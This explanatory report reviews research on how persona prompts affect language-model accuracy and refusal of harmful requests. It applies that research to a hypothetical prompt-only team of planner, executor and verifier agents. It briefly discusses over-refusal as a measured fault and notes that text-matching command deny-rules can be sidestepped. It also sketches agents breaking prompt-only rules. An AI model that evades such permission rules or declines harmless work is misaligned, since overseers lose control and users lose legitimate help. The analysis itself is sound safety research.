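# Effects of persona assignment on language-model safety behaviour and task accuracy

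## What a persona assignment is, and what safety by assigned character assumes

A persona assignment is text that tells a language model who it is, such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are a safety monitor." Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, work by continuing the text they receive, so a persona at the start affects what follows. It visibly changes the style of the model's answers. It may also change how often those answers are correct and which harmful requests the model declines, and these less visible effects matter more for safety. They have become a practical concern because developers now build teams of agents (models that act through software tools, for example by editing files or running programs) and often rely on each agent's character and rules, rather than technical limits, to keep the team's work safe.

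### How a system prompt assigns a persona

Developers usually put the persona, or character, in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation and sets how the model should behave. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors, describes this text as product teams' main control over an application built on a language model, and one that vendors rarely publish. System prompts contain more than an identity, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which covers 1,309 of them, treats "AI Role & Identity" as separate from themes such as deployment and operation.

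The developer writes the persona sentence once, and the application places it in the system prompt, ahead of the user's first message, every time. The model processes the system prompt and the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The persona does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so a developer can switch the same model from a lawyer persona to a firefighter persona between two requests.

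Markers in the sequence show who wrote each part, and training teaches the model to give some writers precedence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts root rules first, and nobody can override them. Next come system-level instructions, which only OpenAI can supply, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that context alone can override. A persona written by a developer has the developer's rank, so it takes precedence over the user's instructions but not over OpenAI's root or system-level rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user's request for a realistic pirate lifts the default guideline against swearing. A character is thus meant to be able to change some behaviour but not the most serious prohibitions. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

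Personas vary widely in length. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers who want a consistent character to describe its personality, background and quirks, and to list common scenarios with the expected responses. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of identity tend to use much shorter personas. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compares scores on bare questions with scores on the same questions preceded by a sentence such as "You are a lawyer", so the difference measures the persona's effect.

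### Identity, rule and permission

"You are a safety monitor" assigns the model a role without instructing it about any particular act. The model has to infer, from what it has learned about people with that title, what a safety monitor does when untested code arrives. A rule, such as "never approve untested code", explicitly states what an agent must or must not do. Anyone with the logs can check whether the agent kept the rule, but there is no comparable check on whether it behaved like a safety monitor.

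Practitioners already separate persona from instructions in principle. OpenAI's prompting guide recommends an "Identity" section for the assistant's purpose, style and broad goals, followed by an "Instructions" section for what the model should do and should never do. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), an analysis of prompts in working applications, divides them in much the same way, with profile, role and persona in one component and goals and instructions in another. The division is less clear in real prompts. OpenAI's own example has an identity line for a coding assistant that helps enforce a certain style of variable name, and then a rule that demands the same style. If such a prompt changes a model's behaviour, the result alone doesn't show whether the identity or the rule caused the change.

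Permissions are enforced by the software around the model. An agent without write access to a file cannot change it, whatever its system prompt contains or whatever text it generates. Anthropic writes in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while written instructions shape only what the model tries to do. It describes the standing instruction files that users write for the agent as "context, not enforced configuration". Teaching slides from UT Austin define this kind of boundary as limits that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

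Permissions also have gaps, and their size depends on how the developer sets the permissions up. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view. A rule that denies one shell command compares text, so the same program called in a different form can get past it. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox for that purpose, in which the operating system restricts access to files and the network.

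An agent's role is its assigned job in a team, such as planner or reviewer. (Programmers also use "role" for the label that shows who sent a message.) Developers can state a role only in words (a prompt-only role) or back it with permissions that stop the agent from reading, editing or approving anything outside it (an enforced role). Two samples in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide to defining helper agents, show how little one can tell about an agent's permissions from its persona. One sample opens with "You are a code reviewer" and has tools for reading and searching files. The other, "a senior code reviewer", also has Bash, a command line it could use to change the code it is reviewing unless another permission stops it.

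### Training and the two scores

In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, such as a legal brief or a villain's monologue, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, usually laid out as conversations, a stage called instruction tuning. OpenAI describes its models as fine-tuned on lists of messages in which the model plays one participant, called the assistant. The assistant is already a kind of character, and an assigned persona is added on top of it. The model retains the ability to write in other voices from pretraining, which is presumably why a single sentence is enough to make it adopt one.

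Refusal training, which also follows pretraining, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Typically the developer shows the model such requests paired with refusals, then has it generate many trial responses and rewards those that decline dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones. The result is a learned tendency in the same parameters that produce all the model's other output. Some products add separate software filters that inspect requests or answers, but the model itself contains no line of code that stops it when a request is harmful. The tendency is therefore not guaranteed to be equally strong under every persona.

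Researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is among the most widely used. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects including law, medicine and mathematics, and the score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Blind guessing gives about 25 per cent. Because the correct option is fixed, the comparison between a persona and no persona doesn't depend on a grader's taste. On 2,000 questions, a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about two points either way, so a one-point gap between two personas means little without a question-by-question comparison. A persona can also change the form of an answer so that the scoring script fails to find the chosen letter and marks a correct answer wrong.

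The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. A high rate is good when the requests are harmful, but declining harmless requests is a fault called over-refusal. Tests for over-refusal often include questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Researchers need both rates because a model that declined everything would score 100 per cent on harmful requests. Suppose a persona raises refusals from 80 to 90 in every 100 harmful requests, and from 5 to 25 in every 100 harmless ones. Together, these figures suggest that the persona has made the model decline more of everything, which the first figure alone would not show. Studies also identify refusals in different ways. Some search for stock phrases of apology and others use a second model to judge, and the two methods can give different results for an answer that opens with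 a warning and then complies, so rates from different studies are hard to compare directly.

### Three characters on one model

Developers use personas for ordinary reasons. One is to set the tone. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* currently says that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", though the company's earlier guidance also promised better accuracy. Another reason is to divide work. A helper agent can search through hundreds of files in a separate conversation and return only a summary, and its system prompt specifies its part of the work. Personas also make a design easier to read. A colleague who opens the definition of an agent called "code-reviewer" can see at once what the agent is for.

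Kim, Kim and colleagues built *TeamBench* (2026) to test agent teams that use a common division of software work: a planner reads the requirements, an executor edits the code, and a verifier gives the final verdict. They enforced these roles with operating-system permissions, but observe that developers more typically specify them in prompts. Suppose a company builds the prompt-only version, using one model for all three agents.

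| Agent | Character | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | "You are a meticulous software architect." | Pass on every requirement. Never edit code. |
| Executor | "You are a pragmatic senior engineer." | Follow the plan. Test every change. Never approve your own work. |
| Verifier | "You are a sceptical safety monitor." | Never approve untested code. Never edit the code under review. Reject any change that exposes payment details. |

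A manager asks for a feature that lets support staff export customer records. The planner turns the request into a plan that requires exports to leave out payment details. The executor writes the code, runs the tests and reports what it did. The verifier compares the plan with the code and the test results, then approves the change or sends it back.

This arrangement is ordinary. According to Anthropic, a helper agent that a developer defines in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it, and inherits tools from it unless the developer restricts them. If the company keeps such defaults, all three agents may be able to edit the code. Only their system prompts then instruct the verifier to leave the code alone and the executor to wait for a verdict.

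### The four assumptions

The company's design assumes that a character does not harm the agent's work, that it leaves refusal intact, that it persists, that the rules take effect, and that the three agents do not all make the same mistake. Experiments or records of use can test each assumption.

1. Does the character cost the accuracy that its job needs? The verifier has to notice when payment details have slipped into the export file. A persona might make its reports sound more sceptical while its reading of the code gets worse, or it might have no effect on the reading at all. The answer may also depend on the job, because a persona's effect on examination questions need not carry over to code review.

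2. Does the character weaken trained refusal, and does it last? If someone asks the executor for a program that would harm people, the model without a persona might decline, and the company is relying on the "pragmatic senior engineer" to decline as well. A change in the other direction has a price too, since a verifier that rejects harmless changes brings the work to a halt. Time adds a further difficulty. Persona drift is the gradual loss of an assigned or default character during a conversation, and by its hundredth review a verifier may have a very long transcript between its system prompt and the code in front of it.

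3. Do the rules bind what the agent does? An agent can repeat a rule correctly when someone asks about it and still break that rule a few steps later. The evidence that counts is the record of actions: whether the verifier opened a file for editing, or whether it approved a change for which no test had run. In a prompt-only team, a broken rule takes effect at once, because no permission stands behind it.

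4. Do different characters fail independently? The case for a separate verifier rests largely on this. If the executor introduces a serious fault in 10 per cent of changes, and the verifier overlooks 10 per cent of faults regardless of which ones they are, a fault gets through in 1 per cent of changes. If the verifier overlooks exactly the faults that the executor makes, the figure is 10 per cent and the review has added nothing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Among the failures they tell organisations to look for are shared weaknesses in agents built on similar models, and agents that reinforce each other's errors where they should check them. The company's three agents share a single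 model, so any independence between them has to come from their characters, their rules and the different information each one receives.

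## Accuracy experiments: what expert and irrelevant personas do

The easiest to test of the four assumptions behind the company's design is that giving an agent a character does not make it less accurate. Most of the experiments use exam questions that a script can mark, so they are weaker evidence about a job such as code review. Early results favoured expert personas. Larger experiments with stricter controls found that expert personas had small and inconsistent benefits, and that irrelevant persona details sometimes reduced accuracy substantially.

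### The early claims

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) described *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* as the first systematic study of role-play and reasoning. They gave ChatGPT a role suited to the task, such as an excellent maths teacher, and collected several replies in character. They then placed the role prompt and one of these replies before every question. ChatGPT answered more questions correctly with a role than without one on ten of twelve datasets. Its scores barely changed on the other two, where it already scored above 97 per cent. Accuracy rose from 53.5 to 63.8 per cent on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options each, and from 23.8 to 84.2 per cent on Last Letter, where the model has to join the final letters of several words.

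Last Letter accuracy rose because ChatGPT wrote out each step before answering when given the role of a teacher. Without a role, it tended to state an answer immediately. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question also prompts this written working, known as a chain of thought, and on its own brought Last Letter to 53.2 per cent. The added sentence did better than the role on two other tasks where ChatGPT did not show its working unprompted, with 98.8 against 89.4 per cent on coin flips and 73.5 against 67.7 per cent on keeping track of objects that people swap. Kong and colleagues concluded that a role indirectly triggers step-by-step reasoning. If so, a model that already writes out its working has less to gain. The explanation does not account for the ten-point gain on AQuA, where ChatGPT already showed its working.

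They also compared eight roles on AQuA.

| Role | Correct answers on AQuA |
|---|---|
| Maths teacher | 63.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% |
| Police officer | 59.8% |
| Farmer | 59.8% |
| Doctor | 56.3% |
| Writer | 55.5% |
| No role | 53.5% |
| Careless student | 51.6% |
| Maths beginner | 45.3% |

AQuA's test set has 254 questions, so the gap between the mathematician and the farmer is a single question. Neither farming nor police work requires much algebra, yet both roles scored six points above the baseline, so expertise in the subject can explain only part of the gain. Small changes of wording also mattered. Adding a sentence to ChatGPT's in-character reply, an invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics, raised the score from 61.4 to 63.8 per cent, or by six questions. The low scores at the bottom of the table are less surprising, because a persona can presumably lead a model to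 make mistakes it would otherwise avoid, but it cannot supply knowledge the model did not acquire in training.

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of expert. Their method generates a description of the specialist best suited to an instruction, then has the model answer as that specialist. They applied it to GPT-3.5 with 52,000 varied instructions. They based their main claim on judgements of answer quality, which favoured the expert version 48.5 per cent of the time. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the same technique on reasoning benchmarks and reports an average accuracy gain of only 1 per cent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five).

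These two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a judge may prefer answers that sound like a specialist's even if they are not correct more often. Some later work measures accuracy separately from how expert an answer sounds. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), for example, has a model grade open-ended answers for accuracy separately from depth of expertise, relevance and clarity. Practical guides were less careful about this distinction. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024) states that combining several expert viewpoints improves factual accuracy as well as depth.

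### A comparison of 162 personas with none

Zheng and colleagues tested personas far more broadly. The revised version of their study, from 2024, covers 162 of them: 112 occupations and 50 social roles such as mother, friend and stranger. They drew 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects and tried every persona in four wordings. Two of the wordings give the persona to the model ("You are a lawyer"), and two give it to the person on the other side ("You are talking to a lawyer"). Each model in the main comparison therefore produced about 1.56 million answers with a persona, as well as its answers to the bare questions. The models came from four open-weight families, which anyone can download: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. (Users who describe themselves before asking a question create a different situation, which Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, examine separately.)

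Some of these models answer many more questions correctly than others, whatever the prompt. To estimate the effect of a persona across all of them, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form it is:

accuracy = control accuracy + persona effect + model offset + error

The model offset accounts for differences in ability between models, such as one with 70 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The persona effect is the average change in accuracy when a given persona precedes the question, and it is defined as zero when there is no persona.

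None of the 162 personas significantly improved accuracy compared with using no persona. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. More of them lowered it on Llama-3-70B, while none significantly changed it on Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B. With 162 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about eight significant differences even if no persona had any effect, so the ecologist persona's low score on Mistral is not a good reason to avoid that persona. The lack of any significant improvement is harder to dismiss, because chance could easily have produced a few.

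Personas that matched the subject of the question, such as a lawyer for a legal question, were slightly more accurate than personas that didn't. The coefficient was 0.004, or four more correct answers in every thousand questions. This difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01) because there were so many answers, but few users would notice it. It also doesn't show that a matching persona is more accurate than no persona at all.

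Other properties of the personas explained little more. Gender-neutral roles such as "parent" did slightly better than gendered ones, and prompts that told the model it was talking to a persona did slightly better than those that told it to be one. Personas closer in meaning to the question tended to score higher, but the correlation varied by model, from 0.39 on Qwen2.5-7B to almost zero on Qwen2.5-72B.

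Zheng and colleagues instructed the models to reply with the number of the chosen option, which limits the comparison with the early claims. If a role helps mainly because the model then writes out its working, this test cannot detect the benefit, since it leaves no room for working. The study is therefore strong evidence that a persona does not improve a model's recall of facts, but weaker evidence about long calculations or code.

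### Why the best persona looks good afterwards

No persona was best overall, but the model often answered a given question correctly under at least one of them. When Zheng and colleagues scored each question using the persona that had done best on it, accuracy rose significantly. Choosing personas after seeing the results is most of the reason each question seems to have a right expert that developers only need to find.

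Suppose that a question has four options and a model chooses blindly. A single guess is wrong with probability 0.75. Ten independent guesses are all wrong with probability 0.75^10, which is about 0.056, so the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.75^10 = 0.944, or 94.4 per cent.

If the ten guesses came from ten personas, 94.4 per cent of the questions would appear to have a suitable expert, even though the personas had no effect. A more realistic model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly under any persona and guess on the remaining 30. Each persona would then score about 77.5. Someone who used the answer key to pick the best of the ten personas for each question would report about 98.3.

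Zheng and colleagues found that most personas on Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 answered nearly the same questions correctly. Choosing a persona after checking the answers therefore improves accuracy less than in this example, where personas guess independently. Users can't get even that smaller gain in practice, because they have no answer key.

A fairer test is to choose the persona before marking the answer, which Zheng and colleagues did in several ways. They tried the persona with the best record on a separate set of training questions, and the persona closest in meaning to the question. They also trained one classifier to identify the question's subject, so that they could assign the best persona from that field, and another to predict which personas would succeed. Most of these methods did only marginally better than picking a persona at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. The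 subject classifier was right about 78 per cent of the time, so its mistakes can hardly explain such a poor result, and correctly matching the persona to the subject must itself add little accuracy.

Some methods let the model make the selection. In *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety, and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (2024), the model invents several experts, answers as each one, merges the answers, and picks the best from the merged and individual versions. This needs no answer key, but any improvement could come from the extra attempts rather than the expert identities. To separate the two, researchers would have to let the model answer the same number of times without personas.

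A company that reviews its own failures can make the same mistake. After a fault reaches customers, its engineers might rerun the review with ten new personas and find that the verifier catches the fault as a "security researcher" after missing it as a "sceptical safety monitor". If the verifier catches such a fault by luck one time in four, at least one of the ten personas will probably succeed. The engineers would need to test the new persona on other faults before replacing the old one.

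### Levels of expertise, names and favourite colours

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) first reviews 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen of these tested only OpenAI models, and several had no control without a persona. The paper then tests nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions on facts, logic and mathematics. These include problems with open-ended answers, which Zheng and colleagues had left out. The researchers set three requirements: an expert persona should do at least as well as no persona, an irrelevant detail should change nothing, and a relevant attribute such as education should have the expected effect.

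Expert personas mostly met the first requirement. Depending on the model and the type of expert, they improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. The best result came from giving Llama-3.1-70B an expert persona suited to each question, such as an expert in ancient history. This significantly improved accuracy on 37 per cent of the tasks and reduced it on none. On Gemma-2-27B, very narrow experts (such as one in Minoan civilisation) reduced accuracy on 22 per cent of the tasks, twice as many as they improved. Expert personas tended to improve accuracy or leave it unchanged in history, but to reduce it or leave it unchanged in physics and engineering.

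Averaged over tasks and models, the effects were small. The researchers ranked personas by how well their field matched the task, from unrelated to related to exact, and each step up added 0.2 percentage points to accuracy. The two steps together add 0.4 points, which matches the coefficient of 0.004 that Zheng and colleagues obtained with a different set of questions. A step in specialisation, for instance from history to ancient history, added 0.8 points, and a step in education added 0.7. On average, focused and narrow experts did significantly better than no persona, but the simple version that most people write, such as "You are an expert in law", was not significantly better.

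Irrelevant details harmed accuracy more. The researchers told the models that their name was, for example, Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green. These details significantly changed accuracy on 14 to 59 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, usually for the worse. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were not significantly more robust.

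That figure uses the worst result on each task from a group of twelve names or six colours. Selecting results after the fact exaggerates harm just as it exaggerates benefit. If twelve names changed a score only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the worst would on average fall about 1.6 points below the baseline. A developer who gives an agent a single name should therefore expect much less harm than the worst case. Selection does not explain all of the harm, however, since a regression over all the results also found that names and colours significantly lowered accuracy on average.

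The researchers tried three remedies. The first added explicit instructions to the persona, including a rule that attributes irrelevant to the task should not affect the quality of the answer. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise its answer in character, and the third combined the two. All three tended to make the smaller models less accurate. On the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they reduced the loss of accuracy caused by names and colours and kept accuracy with expert personas at or above the baseline.

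Developers who follow Anthropic's advice to give a character a background and quirks have a reason, given these results, to measure accuracy again afterwards. The results do not show how much accuracy would fall, because each persona in the experiment had only one attribute, and a character described in several paragraphs may behave differently.

### Agents that act through tools

Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so a persona's small effect on single answers could grow over the course of a task. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, looked for this with 23 personas defined by gender, race or origin, religion or profession, on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The agents had to find and move objects in a simulated household, shop online, play a competitive card game, run operating-system commands and query a database. Apart from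 some of the professions, the personas were irrelevant to these tasks.

Cao and colleagues' headline result is a fall of up to 26.2 per cent. It comes from DeepSeek-V3 in the card game, where the model scored 71.2 without a persona and 45.0 as an agent "from Africa". The difference is 26.2 percentage points, or more than a third of the original score. For the six racial and geographic personas, the study published 90 comparisons with the baseline. The median change, up or down, is 2.0 points, and most of the harm is in the card game.

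| Tasks | Comparisons | Lower | Higher | Unchanged | Median change, up or down | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 | about 12 points | 26.2 points |
| The other four | 72 | 31 | 31 | 10 | 1.0 point | 6.0 points |

Outside the card game, scores rise as often as they fall, as one would expect from random variation. Scores on the household task change only in steps of two points, which suggests that it has about 50 trials and that a four-point change would be two trials. Such a small sample weakens the paper's argument that the agents reproduce social stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini scored 88 per cent of its baseline on household tasks as a man and 108 per cent as a woman, but on 50 trials these differences would be about three more failures and two more successes. On the operating-system and database tasks, which are closest to the software company's work,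 no racial or geographic persona lowered a score by more than 2.7 points.

Performance in the card game was lower with a persona in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the losses were large, but their cause is uncertain. To assign a persona, the researchers placed two messages before the task, one that stated the role and one in which the model accepted it and offered to answer questions. The baseline had neither message. Because the losses were so consistent, the extra exchange may itself have caused some of them, perhaps by preparing the model for a conversation rather than a game. A control with the same two messages and a neutral identity would have settled this.

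The exchange cannot explain the differences between personas, since all of them had it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.0 as a white agent and 45.0 as an African one. Qwen3, by contrast, had its lowest score as a white agent, 37.9 against a baseline of 61.7. Similarly, a Christian persona lowered DeepSeek-V3's card-game score to 48.5 but modestly raised GPT-4o-mini's. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise. If they are real, they are hard to predict, and a developer cannot assume that a persona that was harmless on one model will be harmless on another.

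These results don't show what happens when an agent's persona is its job in a team. Unlike a religious persona, "You are a code reviewer" is relevant to the work, and in a team it usually comes with particular tools and information.

### Where expert prompts still seem to help

The most recent positive finding, and one of the largest, comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, using prompts that combine a role such as mathematician, physician or literacy specialist with an instruction to think step by step. They report gains of up to 44 percentage points, and that their prompts beat the better of two baselines without a role in about two-thirds of cases.

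The two-thirds figure is less impressive than it sounds, because this method of reporting could produce a figure not far from it even if role prompts had no effect. For each open-weight model, the researchers tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions in the prompt, and published only the best of these six results on each benchmark, beside the two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good and only independent luck separated their scores, a role prompt would score highest six times in eight, or 75 per cent of the time. The role prompts resemble one another, so the percentage expected by chance would be somewhat lower.

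Gemma3-12B scored 23.2 per cent on AQuA without a role and 67.3 per cent with one, but the 44-point gain probably has more to do with the form of its answers than with algebra. Its score without a role was close to the 20 per cent expected from blind guessing among five options, while Gemma2-9B, an older and smaller model from the same family, scored over 50 per cent without a role. The scoring script looks for the first piece of text that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, and may well have misread the larger model's replies. Another result also suggests a problem with the form of the answers. As a poet, Gemma2-9B scored 3.9 per cent on AQuA, which is far below blind guessing and unlikely unless most of the replies contain no usable answer.

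A format effect can still be useful to a developer whose software has to read the model's output, even though it is not an improvement in reasoning. The effect can go in either direction. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that require common sense, the best role prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 87.2 to 94.4 per cent and lowered Phi-4's from 73.2 to 40.0 per cent.

Some of the gains are harder to dismiss. Khan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a role but without the step-by-step instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, all six models tested improved, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. GPT-4o-mini rose from 67.3 to 79.9 per cent on AQuA, a difference of 32 questions. Khan and colleagues had chosen roles that had already done well on the same benchmarks, so these figures are probably somewhat too high, but a gain in all six models is unlikely to be only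 luck. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered nearly every score.

One of the more consistent results in this literature is that low-ability personas reduce accuracy. This result appears in the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT and again in *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which tested personas on difficult academic benchmarks. Layperson, young child and toddler personas often reduced accuracy, experts from the wrong field sometimes did, and experts from the right field did not reliably improve it. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) also measured accuracy losses under expert personas. Basil and colleagues advise developers to focus on task-specific instructions instead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nevertheless often encourage users to assign roles, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. In the same piece,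 Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the report, says of personas that "it matters less today".

Meincke's remark is plausible for models trained to reason at length before they answer. If early role prompts worked largely by getting models to write out their steps, these models should need role prompts less. There is little direct evidence. Khan and colleagues tested no models of this kind. According to *Basil et al 2025*, an anonymous set of reading notes, the models in the Wharton report include two that are, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

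As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of how personas affect the accuracy of the frontier models released in 2026. The newest OpenAI model in the study by Khan and colleagues is GPT-4.1, from 2025. Results from older models may not carry over, since even models of the same generation reacted differently to the same persona. A developer can run the missing comparison at modest cost. The software company could collect 200 past changes whose faults it already knows and have its verifier review them twice, once with the rules alone and once with "You are a sceptical safety monitor" added. It could then compare the two reviews change by change, counting both the faults that the verifier missed and the sound changes that it rejected.

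## One experiment that measured accuracy and refusal together

Most accuracy experiments don't measure refusal, so they can't show whether a persona that lowers accuracy also improves safety. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured both on the same models and concluded that personas damage factual accuracy but increase the refusal of harmful requests. In their main results, accuracy on factual questions fell in every model, by 1 to 22 points. The increase in refusals was narrower than their conclusion suggests, because it came from a single persona, a "safety monitor" whose text includes instructions about harmful content.

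### The models, personas and tests

The researchers used six open-weight models. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are ordinary instruction-tuned models. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training small Llama and Qwen models on the output of its larger R1 model. The researchers used the sixth model, Mixtral-8x7B, only in the preliminary experiments.

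Eight of the twelve personas are specialists in writing, roleplay, reasoning, maths, coding, data extraction, science and the humanities. The other four are a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona comes in three lengths. The shortest is a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician." The longest is about 150 tokens and describes the specialist's training, priorities and working habits.

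The study measured knowledge with all 14,042 questions of MMLU. It measured the quality of written answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories, and a larger model scored the answers out of ten. It measured refusal on three collections of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), JailbreakBench (79) and PKU-SafeRLHF (500). The model under study normally judged whether each of its own responses refused the request.

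The main results compare each model's default system prompt with a persona matched to the task, and with the average over all twelve personas. A default prompt can itself include an identity. Qwen's describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. So the researchers also tested an empty system prompt for most of the models.

### How much accuracy the personas cost

MMLU accuracy fell from a baseline of 71.6 per cent to 68.0 with the shortest persona and 66.3 with the longest. Judging by the baseline, the model was probably Qwen2.5-7B. The drops amount to about 500 and 740 fewer correct answers, far too many to be due to chance. The experiment had no control text of the same length without a persona, so it is unclear how much of the extra loss with the longest persona came from its added character detail rather than its added length.

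The damage varied widely by model:

| Model | Default prompt | Empty prompt | Matched persona | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not tested | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 22 points, a much larger effect than Zheng and colleagues found with one-sentence personas. Part of the loss may come from removing Llama's default prompt rather than from the personas, since deleting that prompt without replacing it lowered the score by 4.4 points.

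The scores by subject suggest that the persona interfered with choosing an answer more than it removed knowledge. Llama's accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent. A model that had only lost its knowledge of the subject should still get about 25 per cent by guessing. With about 3,000 questions in that domain, guesses spread evenly over the four letters would almost never score as low as Llama did.

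The scoring method makes such a result possible. The model does not write an answer. The researchers compute how probable it finds each letter as the next token, and take the most probable:

chosen answer = the letter a in {A, B, C, D} with the highest log P(a | persona, examples, question)

Suppose that on one question the model gives the correct answer, B, a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.3. If the persona doubles the weight of A on every question, A overtakes B here (0.6 against 0.5), although the model still has the information that favoured B. A strong enough preference for A would make the model choose it on nearly every question, and its score would then be about the share of questions whose correct answer is A.

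Llama's other scores fit this account. The researchers used the helpful assistant as the matched persona for both the social sciences and MMLU's "other" subjects, because neither has a specialist among the twelve. With that persona, Llama's score fell 55 points in the social sciences but only 6 in the "other" subjects. A general loss of knowledge or attention would presumably have caused a large drop in both. The published scores do not include the answer letters Llama chose, which would show whether this account is correct.

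The helpful assistant results also complicate the claim that *expert* personas reduced accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was unchanged with the matched science and humanities experts, at 68.3 and 63.6 per cent, and fell in those two domains only with the helpful assistant. Scores identical to the first decimal in both domains are a little suspicious and could be a copying error. On Llama, by contrast, accuracy fell by 14 points with the science expert and 15 with the humanities expert.

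### What the safety monitor did to refusals

The study's most striking safety result is that the safety monitor persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. That increase overstates the benefit to a developer who starts from the default prompt. In the main results for Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate is 53.2 per cent with an empty system prompt, 55.7 with the default prompt and 69.6 with the matched persona, here the safety monitor. The gain over the default prompt is therefore about 14 points rather than 18, and amounts to 11 of the 79 requests. With so few requests, each score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

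The larger collections give a better idea of the effect. Each cell outside the last column shows the refusal rate with the default prompt and then with the safety monitor.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean of the three | Mean under all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 → 66.8% | 55.7 → 69.6% | 63.2 → 65.6% | 60.3 → 67.3% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.5 → 96.0% | 68.4 → 68.4% | 93.6 → 97.8% | 85.5 → 87.4% | 85.3% |
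| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 → 79.0% | 19.0 → 29.1% | 73.2 → 77.8% | 52.9 → 62.0% | 53.1% |

Llama's gain on HarmBench is the most convincing because it amounts to 50 more refusals out of 400. Mistral already refused most requests in two of the collections, so it had little room to improve there. It also did not improve on JailbreakBench, where it had plenty of room.

The last column bears on whether assigning any persona makes a model more careful. If the average includes the safety monitor at the same length, the other eleven personas must average 58.7 per cent on Qwen, 85.1 on Mistral and 52.3 on Llama, all slightly below the default prompt. These averages could hide large effects in opposite directions, and the compliant assistant probably lowers them. Still, they don't suggest that a model given a mathematician or critic persona refuses more harmful requests than a model with no persona.

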